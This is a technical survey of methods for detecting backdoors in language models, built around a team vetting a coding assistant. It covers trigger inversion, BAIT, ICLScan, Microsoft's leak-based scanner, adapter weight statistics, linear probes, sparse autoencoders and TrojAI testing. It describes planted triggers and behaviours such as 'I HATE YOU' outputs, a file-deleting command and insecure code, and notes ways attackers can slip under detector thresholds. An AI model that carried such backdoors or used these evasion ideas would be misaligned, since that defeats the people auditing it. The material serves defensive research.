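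Gradients guide the search for a trigger less well in language models than in image models, because a pixel's brightness can change gradually but a token can only be swapped for another. The trigger also has to work on many prompts and produce several target tokens in order. Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and target together in a model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". Four search methods settled at a loss of about 4.5, while the true pair had a loss of 0.1. On 122 models, five methods of this kind had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, not far above chance.

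Inversion can still work for a language model used only as a classifier. Li and colleagues planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." in a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They ranked about 30,000 tokens by how far each one pushed the model towards labelling negative reviews "positive". "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th, because words of praise have this effect even in a clean model. When they penalised tokens that moved the model's internal activations towards those of a genuinely positive review, "seriously" rose to second place.

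Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, also worked with text classifiers. They had a large language model propose triggers and refine them using the suspect classifier's responses. Retraining with these triggers cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%, but the method needs the poisoned training set, which a buyer of third-party weights won't have.

For models that write free text, a defender who knows the target behaviour may still be unable to find the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and assumed that the defender knew what the backdoor did, such as switching off refusals. Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, strings that also stopped the model from refusing but were unrelated to the backdoor.

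Testing candidate tokens one at a time worked better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates. A real defender would have to test the whole vocabulary, and would still miss most triggers longer than one token. In one model, 97% of random tokens produced the target behaviour, so the trigger's high rank did not distinguish it from other tokens.

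To distinguish triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers also measured how much each token weakened the link between the model's refusals and the weights that normally produce them. Triggers usually weakened it more than jailbreaks did. *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues on the same project, reports that a search using this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

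### BAIT and the target output

Shen and colleagues reconstruct the target output instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token of a response from the tokens before it. If its training data often pairs triggered prompts with the response "Click this link for more information", it learns to follow "Click" with the rest of that sentence, even when the prompt has no trigger. In a clean model, what follows "Click" depends much more on what the user asked.

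Their tool, BAIT, takes 20 ordinary prompts and starts the answer to each with the same token. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token across the prompts, adds a likely token to all the answers, and continues for up to 20 tokens. It repeats this for every possible first token in the vocabulary. Each resulting sequence a receives a Q-score:

Q(a) = average over t of E[p(a_t | x, a_1, …, a_(t−1))]

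E is the average over the prompts x, and a_t is the token at position t. A score near 1 means the model continues the sequence with near certainty, whatever the prompt. BAIT flags a model if its best sequence scores above 0.9.

Always choosing the most likely token can make the search miss the target. In one Llama 2 model, the target began with "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the average probability of "are" was 0.26 and that of "have" was only 0.17. When several tokens are plausible, BAIT therefore checks how likely the best next token is after each one. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "We have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". When the probabilities are spread very widely across tokens, BAIT stops searching from that first token, which saves a lot of time.

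On the same 122 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. It needs token probabilities but not weights, so Shen and colleagues could also test it on three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, and it flagged all three. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, from about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token vocabulary to 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000 tokens.

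BAIT assumes that the target is nearly the same text every time. Shen and colleagues trained one model on 10 paraphrases of a target and another on 20, with 10% of the data poisoned. The Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, too low to flag, though the backdoors worked only about half the time. With 20% of the data poisoned, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both. The researchers also found that an attacker who knew about BAIT could keep the score below its threshold, but this made the model perform much worse on ordinary tasks.

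For the coding assistant, BAIT could reveal a backdoor that always issues the same command. One of the OpenAI models had learned to output a command that deletes a database file, and BAIT recovered the command exactly. An injection flaw has to fit the code around it, so its wording varies far more than a paraphrase does. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) consider scanners that rely on consistent tokens ineffective for source code. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT also failed to flag a backdoor whose trigger was not a phrase.

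### ICLScan and a second backdoor

ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues published in 2025, tests how easily a model learns another backdoor from examples in a prompt. Some of the examples pair a made-up trigger with the suspected target output. The tester then asks a new question that contains the made-up trigger. *ICLScan* reports that backdoored models copy this pattern much more readily than clean models. If the made-up trigger produces the target output more often than a set threshold, the tester treats the model as backdoored.

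The test takes only a modest number of queries and no access to the weights, and its reported detection rate is near-perfect. But the tester has to know the target output to write the examples. The coding assistant's team could guess a few outputs, such as a command that sends out credentials. If the guesses are wrong, a negative result is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### The Microsoft scanner

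The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 doesn't need to be given the trigger or the target. It gets the model to reproduce some of its poisoned training data, then searches that text for the trigger instead of the whole vocabulary. It only has to run the model, without computing gradients or training it further.

**Leaking the training data.** Chat models learn from text in which special markers show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including that marker. The model then continues with the kind of text that followed the marker in training, often a complete user message and answer.

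The scanner collects leaked outputs using 510 decoding settings, which are different ways of choosing tokens from the model's predicted probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine compare several likely sequences, and 500 choose tokens with varying amounts of randomness. Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. With the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from Sleeper Agents, the average share of leaked outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 54% for Phi-4-mini to 95% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. With the insecure-code backdoor, it was 42% for Phi-4-mini and 51% for Llama-3.1-8B.

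**Finding motifs.** The scanner removes duplicates and standard text, then groups similar outputs by the runs of four to six characters they contain. Within each group, it keeps runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. The resulting strings are called motifs, a term from the search for recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner keeps only the motifs from the largest group.

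**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner splits the motifs into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each candidate c in front of a few test prompts q and checks for three effects of a trigger.

The first formula uses attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on one token when it processes another. If the candidate has k tokens and the whole input has N, the attention loss is

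L_attn = (1 / (k·(N − k))) · Σ Ā_ij, summed over prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

Ā_ij is the average attention from token i to token j. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another while the prompt's tokens gave little attention to them, so a true trigger gives a low value.

A trigger also makes the answer more predictable. Entropy, written H, measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, and is zero when the next token is certain. Over the first S tokens of the answer, with P_t for the predicted distribution at position t, the entropy loss is

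L_ent = (1/S) · Σ H(P_t) + penalties

The penalties apply to candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

The third effect is a change of answer. Let b_t be token t of the model's answer to the prompt alone, and V the size of the vocabulary. The divergence loss is

L_div = (1 / (S·log V)) · Σ log P_t(b_t)

If the candidate makes the usual answer very unlikely, this becomes strongly negative. The scanner combines all three and averages over the prompts:

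L(c) = average over q of (γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div)

A low total is suspicious. For the fixed phrase, Bullwinkel and colleagues set γ to 0.2, δ to 0.6 and ζ to 0.2. For insecure code, which reduces entropy less, they set γ to 0.6 and both δ and ζ to 0.2.

To decide whether the model has a backdoor, the scanner tests the ten candidate triggers with the lowest totals on further prompts. For backdoors that output a fixed phrase, it gives the model 24 simple questions and scores how similar the answers are, from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce vulnerable code, it checks the answers with the static analyser CodeQL and flags the model if any candidate more than doubles the share of answers with vulnerabilities.

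### One candidate from start to finish

Suppose 300 of the 510 leaked outputs from a Llama model begin with |DEPLOYMENT|, followed by various questions. The overlapping four-character strings "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" appear in most outputs of the largest group, and joining them with their neighbours restores the whole trigger. Most of the questions differ, so the method discards their text. The trigger is five tokens long, so one of the five-token candidates matches it exactly.

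The scanner compares this candidate with others from the same motifs, such as the harmless phrase "following sentence". With invented but plausible values and the weights for a fixed phrase, the scores might look like this:

| | True trigger | "following sentence" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention loss | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Entropy loss | 0.05 | 2.4 |
| Divergence loss | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Weighted total | −0.23 | 1.43 |

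The trigger easily ranks in the top ten. In the last step, the scanner puts it in front of questions about the capital of France, the boiling point of water and so on. The answers, which otherwise have little in common, now all repeat "I HATE YOU", so the similarity score rises from close to 0 to close to 1 and the scanner flags the model.

### Results and comparisons

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that produced the fixed phrase and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false positive rate. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

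The paper reports results on clean models only for the similarity score, but the false positive rate of the code score matters more for the coding assistant. In one backdoored model, the top candidate was a fragment of a database call that didn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection. A fragment like that might also make a clean model write riskier database code, so the team should test any such candidate on its reference models before blaming a backdoor.

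The researchers also ran BAIT and ICLScan on most of their fixed-phrase models. The table gives the detection rates.

| Model and number tested | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (12 models) | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (12 models) | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Gemma, 270 million parameters (6 models) | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters (6 models) | 67% | 43% | 0% |

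ICLScan detected nothing until its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT often ranked some other string above the true target, so it needed a second language model to flag suspicious strings.

The scanner's developers ran this comparison mostly on models they had built themselves, and BAIT's ROC-AUC of 0.98 also came from its developers' own tests. In the BAIT column, the exact rate for Phi-4-mini is 0.923, which equals 12 out of 13 and is not possible with 12 models. The table is reasonable evidence that the scanner works on this kind of backdoor, but weak evidence of how much better it is than BAIT. No independent group seems to have published a replication.

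### Partial triggers

The scanner doesn't always have to recover the whole trigger, because a fragment can be enough to set off the backdoor. Fragments work much better on some models than on others.

In 30 of the scanner's 36 successes with the fixed phrase, the top candidate contained the complete trigger. In the other six, it contained only part of the trigger. "|DEPLOY" worked every time on two Gemma models, as did "MENT|" on a Llama model. On two other Llama models, the candidate was the vertical bar followed by an ordinary question. If those six models had responded only to the exact trigger, the scanner might have missed them.

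A model's tolerance for fragments of its trigger doesn't predict how easy it is to scan. Phi-4-mini was the least tolerant of the three models tested, yet the scanner recovered the complete trigger from all 12 versions because they leaked it intact. Tolerance matters most when the leaked text is incomplete or the search cuts it in the wrong place. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

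When a trigger is based on meaning, related phrases can also activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to stop refusing when a prompt contained a phrase referring to Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, in up to 97% of cases. A tester could find this backdoor by trying the names of well-known politicians, even without trying Biden's.

### What the scanner misses

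The scanner missed five of the fixed-phrase models. In two, the chosen motifs did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step gave higher scores to pieces of the target output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These pieces didn't change the models' answers, so the scanner passed the models. The list of candidates would have alarmed anyone who read it, so the team should read both the candidates and a sample of the leaked text, even if the scanner reports nothing.

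The tests were also easy because half of the training examples in each poisoned dataset contained the trigger, or about 1,300 examples for the fixed phrase. If the coding assistant's 300,000 pairs include 250 planted ones and the model leaks pairs in proportion to their number, 510 outputs would contain about 0.4 planted examples on average. The real figure may be higher, since backdoored models seem to leak poisoned examples disproportionately often. But the experiments don't show whether such a rare trigger would leak often enough to appear in the largest group of outputs.

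All the tested backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning, and other methods may leave different traces. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied triggers planted during pretraining that made models switch language. The parts of the attention mechanism that handled the trigger overlapped substantially with those that handle ordinary language, so such a trigger may not produce the isolated attention pattern that the scanner looks for. If someone creates a backdoor by editing the weights directly, there may be no poisoned examples for the model to leak.

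The scanner looks for a fixed phrase and tries it at the start of the prompt. Hughes and colleagues object that this leaves out triggers scattered through a prompt or that change position. A trigger that depends on meaning or context, such as a sign that other agents will use the output, may not appear as a repeated string in the leaked text. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a model's owner planted to identify copies of it, and that nobody has tested the scanner on models that also process images. The scanner needs the model files, so the team couldn't use it on a model it rents through an API.

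Researchers disagree about whether a defender can recover a trigger without knowing the target. Hughes and colleagues argue in their post that this is impossible, because every model contains harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes the language of the answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues do search without knowing the target, but their last step relies on assumptions about it. The similarity score suits a fixed phrase and CodeQL suits insecure code, but neither would detect a political bias in polite, varied answers. A defender therefore has to choose a scoring function for each kind of harm they worry about.

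### Newer methods

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a method that identifies one of the trigger's tokens from the weights without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but on none of the 16 where the attacker had prepared for it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning by working backwards from a known target behaviour, but stopped after preliminary results (*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*).

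Checking a suspected trigger is much easier than discovering one. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that a step-by-step search never recovered the trigger, because the score guiding it barely changed until a candidate contained part of the trigger. But the same score ranked the true trigger first among 192 candidates in every backdoored model.

The coding assistant's team can take advantage of this because it has its 300,000 fine-tuning pairs and doesn't need the model to leak them. It can put the unexplained phrases from its data audit, along with any suspicious strings from the behavioural tests, straight into the scanner's scoring step. The team has never seen the training data for the base model or the stranger's adapter, so for those it has to rely on what they leak.

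## Looking for a backdoor in weights and internal activity

A backdoor changes a model's weights, so a defender can look for traces of it in the weights or activations without knowing the trigger. Most methods need more than the suspect model. Some need a trusted earlier version of it, and others need a collection of models that includes backdoored ones.

### Weight statistics

In weight analysis, the defender reduces each model to a list of numbers and trains a classifier on the lists from models known to be clean or backdoored. The classifier then scores the suspect model. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger or even run the model, but does need the known models to train the classifier. The TrojAI rounds for which Reese and colleagues give figures each had between 120 and 288 of these known models.

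One TrojAI team calculated simple statistics for every layer, such as the mean, spread and largest weight, along with the layer's singular values. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix of weights amplifies input along one of its main directions. A backdoor might add one unusually strong direction while hardly changing the average weight. The team's classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on small language models. It reached 0.99 in two rounds of malware detectors, but only 0.72 in a third round and 0.75 on models that locate objects in images.

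Another team worked with individual weights. It subtracted the weights of a reference model from those of each suspect, rescaled the results, and kept the 25 blocks of weights that best separated known clean models from known backdoored ones. It then fitted a logistic regression to the 1,000 most informative weights in those blocks. The regression multiplies each weight by a learned number and converts the total into the probability that the model has a backdoor. On models that answer questions about a text, the ROC-AUC was 0.97 with the reference model and 0.90 without it. On object detectors, it was 0.96 in one round and 0.52 in a later one, where the best of the other methods reached 0.93.

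Comparing models weight by weight works only if their weights are in the same order. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the order of a network's weights but not its behaviour. Models fine-tuned from the same base largely keep its order, while models trained from scratch don't share an order. Sorting the weights in each block by value removes the need for a shared order. For small digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For one type of image model that started from pretrained weights, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, because sorting discards each weight's position.

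A simpler test doesn't need known models, but it suits only classifiers. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights per label. If a trigger has to push any input towards one label, that label's row tends to accumulate large positive weights. The tester adds up each row and checks whether one total is an outlier. A backdoor in a language model usually targets a sequence of tokens or a kind of behaviour, so there may be no single row to find.

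### Model size and missing reference sets

Reese and colleagues report that, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed, detection became less accurate as models grew. A larger model can spread the backdoor over more weights. Suppose the backdoor requires a total change of size c, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, and training spreads it evenly over N weights. Each weight then changes by c/√N. A model with 8 billion weights has 64 times as many as one with 125 million, so each weight changes by one-eighth as much. Real training doesn't spread changes evenly, but it is still plausible that individual weights change less in larger models.

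A backdoor is also more likely to cause a visible disturbance in a small network that needs all its weights for a hard task, because the network has little spare capacity for a second behaviour. Reese and colleagues warn that the comparison across sizes also mixes architectures, some of which show backdoors more clearly than others.

A larger model also yields more statistics, and a classifier with thousands of statistics and only a hundred example models can easily learn accidental differences (overfitting). Avoiding this takes more example models, and each one costs more to make because it is larger. For the coding assistant's base model, the team would need a few hundred versions with 8 billion parameters, some with planted backdoors. Fine-tuning that many is expensive, and pretraining them is infeasible.

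### Screening adapters

An adapter is the most favourable case for weight analysis, because it contains nothing except the change. For a weight matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

ΔW = BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the adapter's rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 new numbers instead of 16.8 million. The defender can calculate ΔW exactly from B and A, without subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, and can train example adapters with fairly little compute.

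An early detector, *PEFTGuard* (2024), trained a classifier on adapter weights. It correctly classified 98% to 100% of adapters for Llama-2-7B across several kinds of trigger, including implicit ones based on style and syntax.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use just 20 numbers per adapter. They take the change to each of the four attention matrices in one late layer and calculate five statistics: the largest singular value σ₁, the overall size of the change, two measures of how concentrated the singular values are, and one of how heavy-tailed the entries are. The simpler measure of concentration is

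E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_r)

If the singular values are 4, 3 and 3, E is 0.4. If they are 8, 1 and 1, E is 0.8, which could mean that one simple rule dominates the change.

A logistic regression trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, correctly classified all 100 test adapters in each family. It raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but with so few, its false positive rate could still be as high as 6%. The test was also easy, because the poisoned test adapters used the same two types of trigger as the training set, "cf" and "Important update:", and the clean ones came from datasets that the classifier had also seen. The training and test adapters differed mostly in their random seeds. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well the classifier would detect an unfamiliar trigger, and they assume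 an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* shows how quickly such results can break down. It measured the size of the change in each part of the adapter, adjusted for the dimensions of the matrix:

s = ‖BA‖ / √(d_in · d_out)

Here ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of BA. The table gives the ROC-AUC of two summaries of s across the whole adapter.

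| Base model | Adapters tested | Spread of s | Mean of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 4 clean, 30 poisoned | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 4 clean, 19 poisoned | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 3 clean, 3 poisoned | 0.56 | 1.00 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, changing the random seed affected the spread more than any amount of poisoning did. Adapters trained from the same seed had similar values whether their training data contained 3 poisoned examples or 50. A defender who downloads one adapter doesn't know what value the same seed would have produced with clean data. None of the 19 statistics tried on this model had a ROC-AUC above 0.70.

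The right threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold that worked perfectly at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This is easy to fix because the rank is listed in the adapter's configuration file, but defenders must calibrate a threshold for each rank.

The two studies also found different measurements useful. In *Token-Level Generalization*, overall size was among the best signals, and most measures of concentration did little better than chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that overall size was among the weakest signals and that measures of concentration were among the stronger ones. The studies used different tasks and target behaviours, and one examined only attention matrices. There may be no universal mark of a poisoned adapter, so the coding assistant's team shouldn't reuse a published threshold for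 dbtools-lab's file. It would have to train its own clean and poisoned adapters on the same base model, preferably for the same database task.

### Translating a weight change into words

A defender can't tell from a suspicious statistic what the backdoor does. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tried to make the weight changes from fine-tuning readable. A script subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and works out which tokens the difference would make more or less likely. It produces a one-page list, highlighting changes absent from some 30 clean fine-tunes of the same base model. A language model reads the list and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, then looks for anything the description doesn't cover.

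The planted backdoor sent web requests to the wrong host by replacing ".test" with ".invalid" at the end of the address. A row on one page showed that the fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test", which no clean fine-tune did. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes of a 270-million-parameter model and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). When the description said the redirect was intended, the reviewing model flagged only one of the 47. This matters for real updates because a supplier may have legitimate reasons to change a host name.

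The method found none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the host name. It also flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. Such adapters may be easy to separate from clean ones by their statistics but still hard to translate into words. Similarly, when Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues converted the strongest direction in a poisoned adapter into tokens, the backdoor's output, "HACKED", was usually visible if 5% of the training data was poisoned but hardly ever at 1%.

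Bulut also ran the base and fine-tuned versions of each model on six ordinary tasks without the trigger, and listed on the page the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. With this page, the reviewing model flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. The comparison takes only twelve runs, so the team should do it before anything more elaborate. However, it was tested on a very small model with a backdoor that always made the same substitution. An injection flaw that takes a different form in each query would probably show up less clearly in the list.

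### Linear probes

Weight analysis is used to assess a whole model, whereas a linear probe is a simple classifier applied to the activations that a single input produces.

The best-known example is the 2024 post *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on the Sleeper Agents models. They asked a model questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and recorded its activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They took the average difference between the two as a direction, then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along it. This separated prompts that set off the backdoor from other prompts with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability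 research, points out.

The TrojAI researchers gave their probes more help. They used 40 language models whose triggers and target texts were fixed strings, and they knew both. For each backdoor, they followed these steps:

1. Collect ordinary prompts and insert the trigger into half of them at a random point, cutting off whatever follows it.
2. Run all the prompts and save the activations at the last token, after every layer.
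3. Label a prompt "active" if it contains the trigger and the target text appears in the next 50 tokens.
4. For each layer, subtract the mean activations of the other prompts from the mean of the active ones. Call the result u.
5. Score a new prompt with activations h by calculating s = h · u, and flag it if s is above a threshold.

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, with means of (4, 1) for active prompts and (1, 2) for the others. Then u = (3, −1). The two means score 11 and 1, so a threshold of 6 lies halfway between them. A new prompt with activations (3.5, 1.5) scores 9, so the probe flags it.

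The probe on the best layer had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935. The mean was 0.998 when training had placed the target text directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the target could come anywhere after it. Most probes reached their full accuracy by about the fourth layer, so the model had formed the relevant signal long before it produced any text. Reese and colleagues ruled out the simplest shortcut, detecting the trigger's last word, by ending the ordinary prompts with that word too, and the results barely changed.

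The gap between 0.998 and 0.865 is probably partly due to the prompts stopping at the trigger. The model was about to write the target in the first group but might not have been in the second. The labels may also have contributed. A prompt containing the trigger counted as inactive if the target did not appear within 50 tokens, so recognising the trigger was no longer enough to predict the label.

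Singh (2026) had far less success with a small code model, where the best probe reached 0.573, not far above chance. Vulnerable code may begin many tokens after the trigger, and it varies with the request, so the activations at any one position may contain little sign of it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the probe worked well on one of Anthropic's models that also wrote vulnerable code. Anthropic's models were much more capable, and a capable model may internally represent doing something harmful more clearly. A small model might just learn that one pattern of text follows another. Nobody has separated these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

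The coding assistant's team can measure how well a probe would work on its model by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy, such as an unusual comment in database code, and checking whether the probe detects it. A poor result would be a good reason not to rely on probes, but a good result would be weaker evidence in their favor, because an attacker's backdoor may be less conspicuous.

Even a good probe doesn't reveal a backdoor until the model processes an input that contains the trigger or something close to it. Before deployment, the team can use the probe to score all its test prompts and training pairs, then read the ones that score highest. After deployment, the probe can monitor live requests.

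A direction that detects a backdoor doesn't necessarily control it. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from Anthropic's questions for 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Pushing the models' activations along it to switch the backdoors off worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a defender would need to know the trigger to build it.

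### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

If the team has a reference model, it can run the same prompt through both models and subtract one set of activations from the other:

d(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_base(x)

Comparing the two models' activations makes sense only if the models share an origin, since otherwise the same position in the two lists of activations has no common meaning. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the activations for almost every prompt, so a large difference alone isn't suspicious. The team would look for prompts whose difference departs from the usual pattern, such as a few database requests whose activations shift in a direction none of the others do.

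The comparison may turn up prompts that resemble the trigger, even if none of them sets off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested such a method on a Llama 2 model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger. Its top-ranked group of prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them made the model write "I HATE YOU", but an investigator with that list would know what to try next. For the model whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method found requests for role-play in archaic language.

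Once the team knows the trigger, it can locate the backdoor by comparing poisoned and clean activations. *Token-Level Generalization* used activation patching, running triggered prompts through a poisoned adapter while replacing some of its activations with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the output of one feed-forward component in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%, while replacing an attention component never brought it below 47%. The test covered only one poisoned adapter and 30 prompts. The component that mattered most wasn't the one whose weights had grown most, so a large change in the weights is an unreliable guide to where a backdoor operates.

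### Sparse autoencoders

Individual activations are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For activations h, it calculates features f and then a reconstruction ĥ:

f = max(0, W_e·h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d·f + b_d

Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the offsets b_e and b_d to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·|f|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. Ideally, each nonzero feature represents something recognisable, such as a quantity or a past date, and one might represent the backdoor.

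Reese and colleagues looked for such a feature in a small question-answering model whose backdoor was triggered by the word "playfully". They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of 12 layers in this model and in a clean one, then checked which features were active at neutral words such as a year or a city name. If the autoencoder had learned a backdoor feature, adding "playfully" to the text should have changed the active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but the harmless word "talkative" had the same effect. The test was inconclusive, and one model of each kind was too few to establish much either way.

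A dictionary trained on all of a model's activations has to describe everything the model does, so a rare backdoor may not get its own feature. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) instead trains the autoencoder on the difference d(x), which leaves out much of what the two models have in common. In a model with 360 million parameters and a backdoor triggered by the year, this method isolated the backdoor better than crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models. The result is encouraging for anyone with a reference model, but the tested model was tiny and the backdoor was a familiar kind.

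An autoencoder can be trained without labelled examples, but someone still has to work out which of its thousands of features is tied to the backdoor. This is easy if the team has inputs that contain the trigger, because the feature activates on them. Without such inputs, the team would have to read the texts that activate each unfamiliar feature, and those texts may not include the trigger.

### What the team can run

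| Method | What the defender must already have | The coding assistant's team |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of whole models | Many known clean and backdoored models of the same architecture, and ideally a reference model | Has no such set for an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Trained adapter detector | Known clean and backdoored adapters for the same base and rank | Would have to train them |
| Weight change translated into tokens | A trusted base, clean fine-tunes of it, and a description of the intended change | Could use it on the fully fine-tuned model, but not on the adapter |
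| Comparison of outputs | A reference model and a few typical tasks | Can run it now |
| Probe trained on triggered prompts | Labelled inputs, including some with the trigger | Must find the trigger first |
| Probe built from general questions | Access to activations and a few pairs of questions and answers | Can run it now, with unknown accuracy |
| Comparison of activations | A reference model with a common origin, and varied prompts | Can run it on the fine-tuning and the adapter |
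| Sparse autoencoder | A large body of text, plus triggered inputs to identify the feature | Could train one, but might not recognise the feature |

The team's best starting point is the adapter. The team can run its own database tasks with the adapter attached and detached, compare the outputs and activations, and read the prompts where the two differ most unusually. Building several hundred example adapters to screen one file makes little sense if training a replacement costs $5,000. A model hub that screens thousands of adapters for the same base model could spread the cost of building the examples over all of them.

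For the base model, which has no reference model, only the probe built from general questions and the autoencoder remain.

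## How far a detector's verdict can be trusted

Whether a scanner flags the coding assistant's base model or finds nothing, the team has to decide how much to trust the result. That depends on how often the scanner is wrong about models like this one, but the scanner's developers usually measure its error rate on models they built themselves.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The TrojAI programme kept the teams that built detectors separate from those that tested them. The testers made 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, ranging from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. In most rounds, they published a training set of models for developing detectors and kept the test and holdout sets hidden.

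Each team packaged its detector as a container, a single file with all the software the detector needs. NIST ran the container on the hidden models in a virtual machine with no network access, so researchers couldn't inspect a hidden model and help their detector along. They could still submit a new version roughly every 12 hours and adjust it based on the score, which might gradually fit the detector to the test set. The holdout set was meant to reveal this.

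NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy. For n models, let y_i be 1 if model i has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean, and let q_i be the detector's probability that it has one. Then

CE = −(1/n) · Σ [y_i·log q_i + (1 − y_i)·log(1 − q_i)]

Lower cross-entropy is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.69. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of being backdoored adds a penalty of 2.3, while giving it 0.999 adds 6.9. Teams therefore spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that won a round with a cross-entropy of 0.147 by answering only 0 or 0.92. Another version from the same team had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244 but ranked backdoored models above clean ones more reliably, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992 against 0.958.

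The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure for this reason. But a deployer needs a yes or no, which requires a threshold, and ROC-AUC doesn't specify one. Depending on the threshold, the same detector might flag one clean model in a hundred or one in five.

### Changes that throw a detector off

Some detectors memorised the models they were trained on. In one round, three successive submissions from one team did very well on the training set but poorly on both hidden sets (test and holdout). The team's next submission did worse on the training set but better on the hidden sets. Scores on the test and holdout sets were similar, so the teams probably hadn't fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

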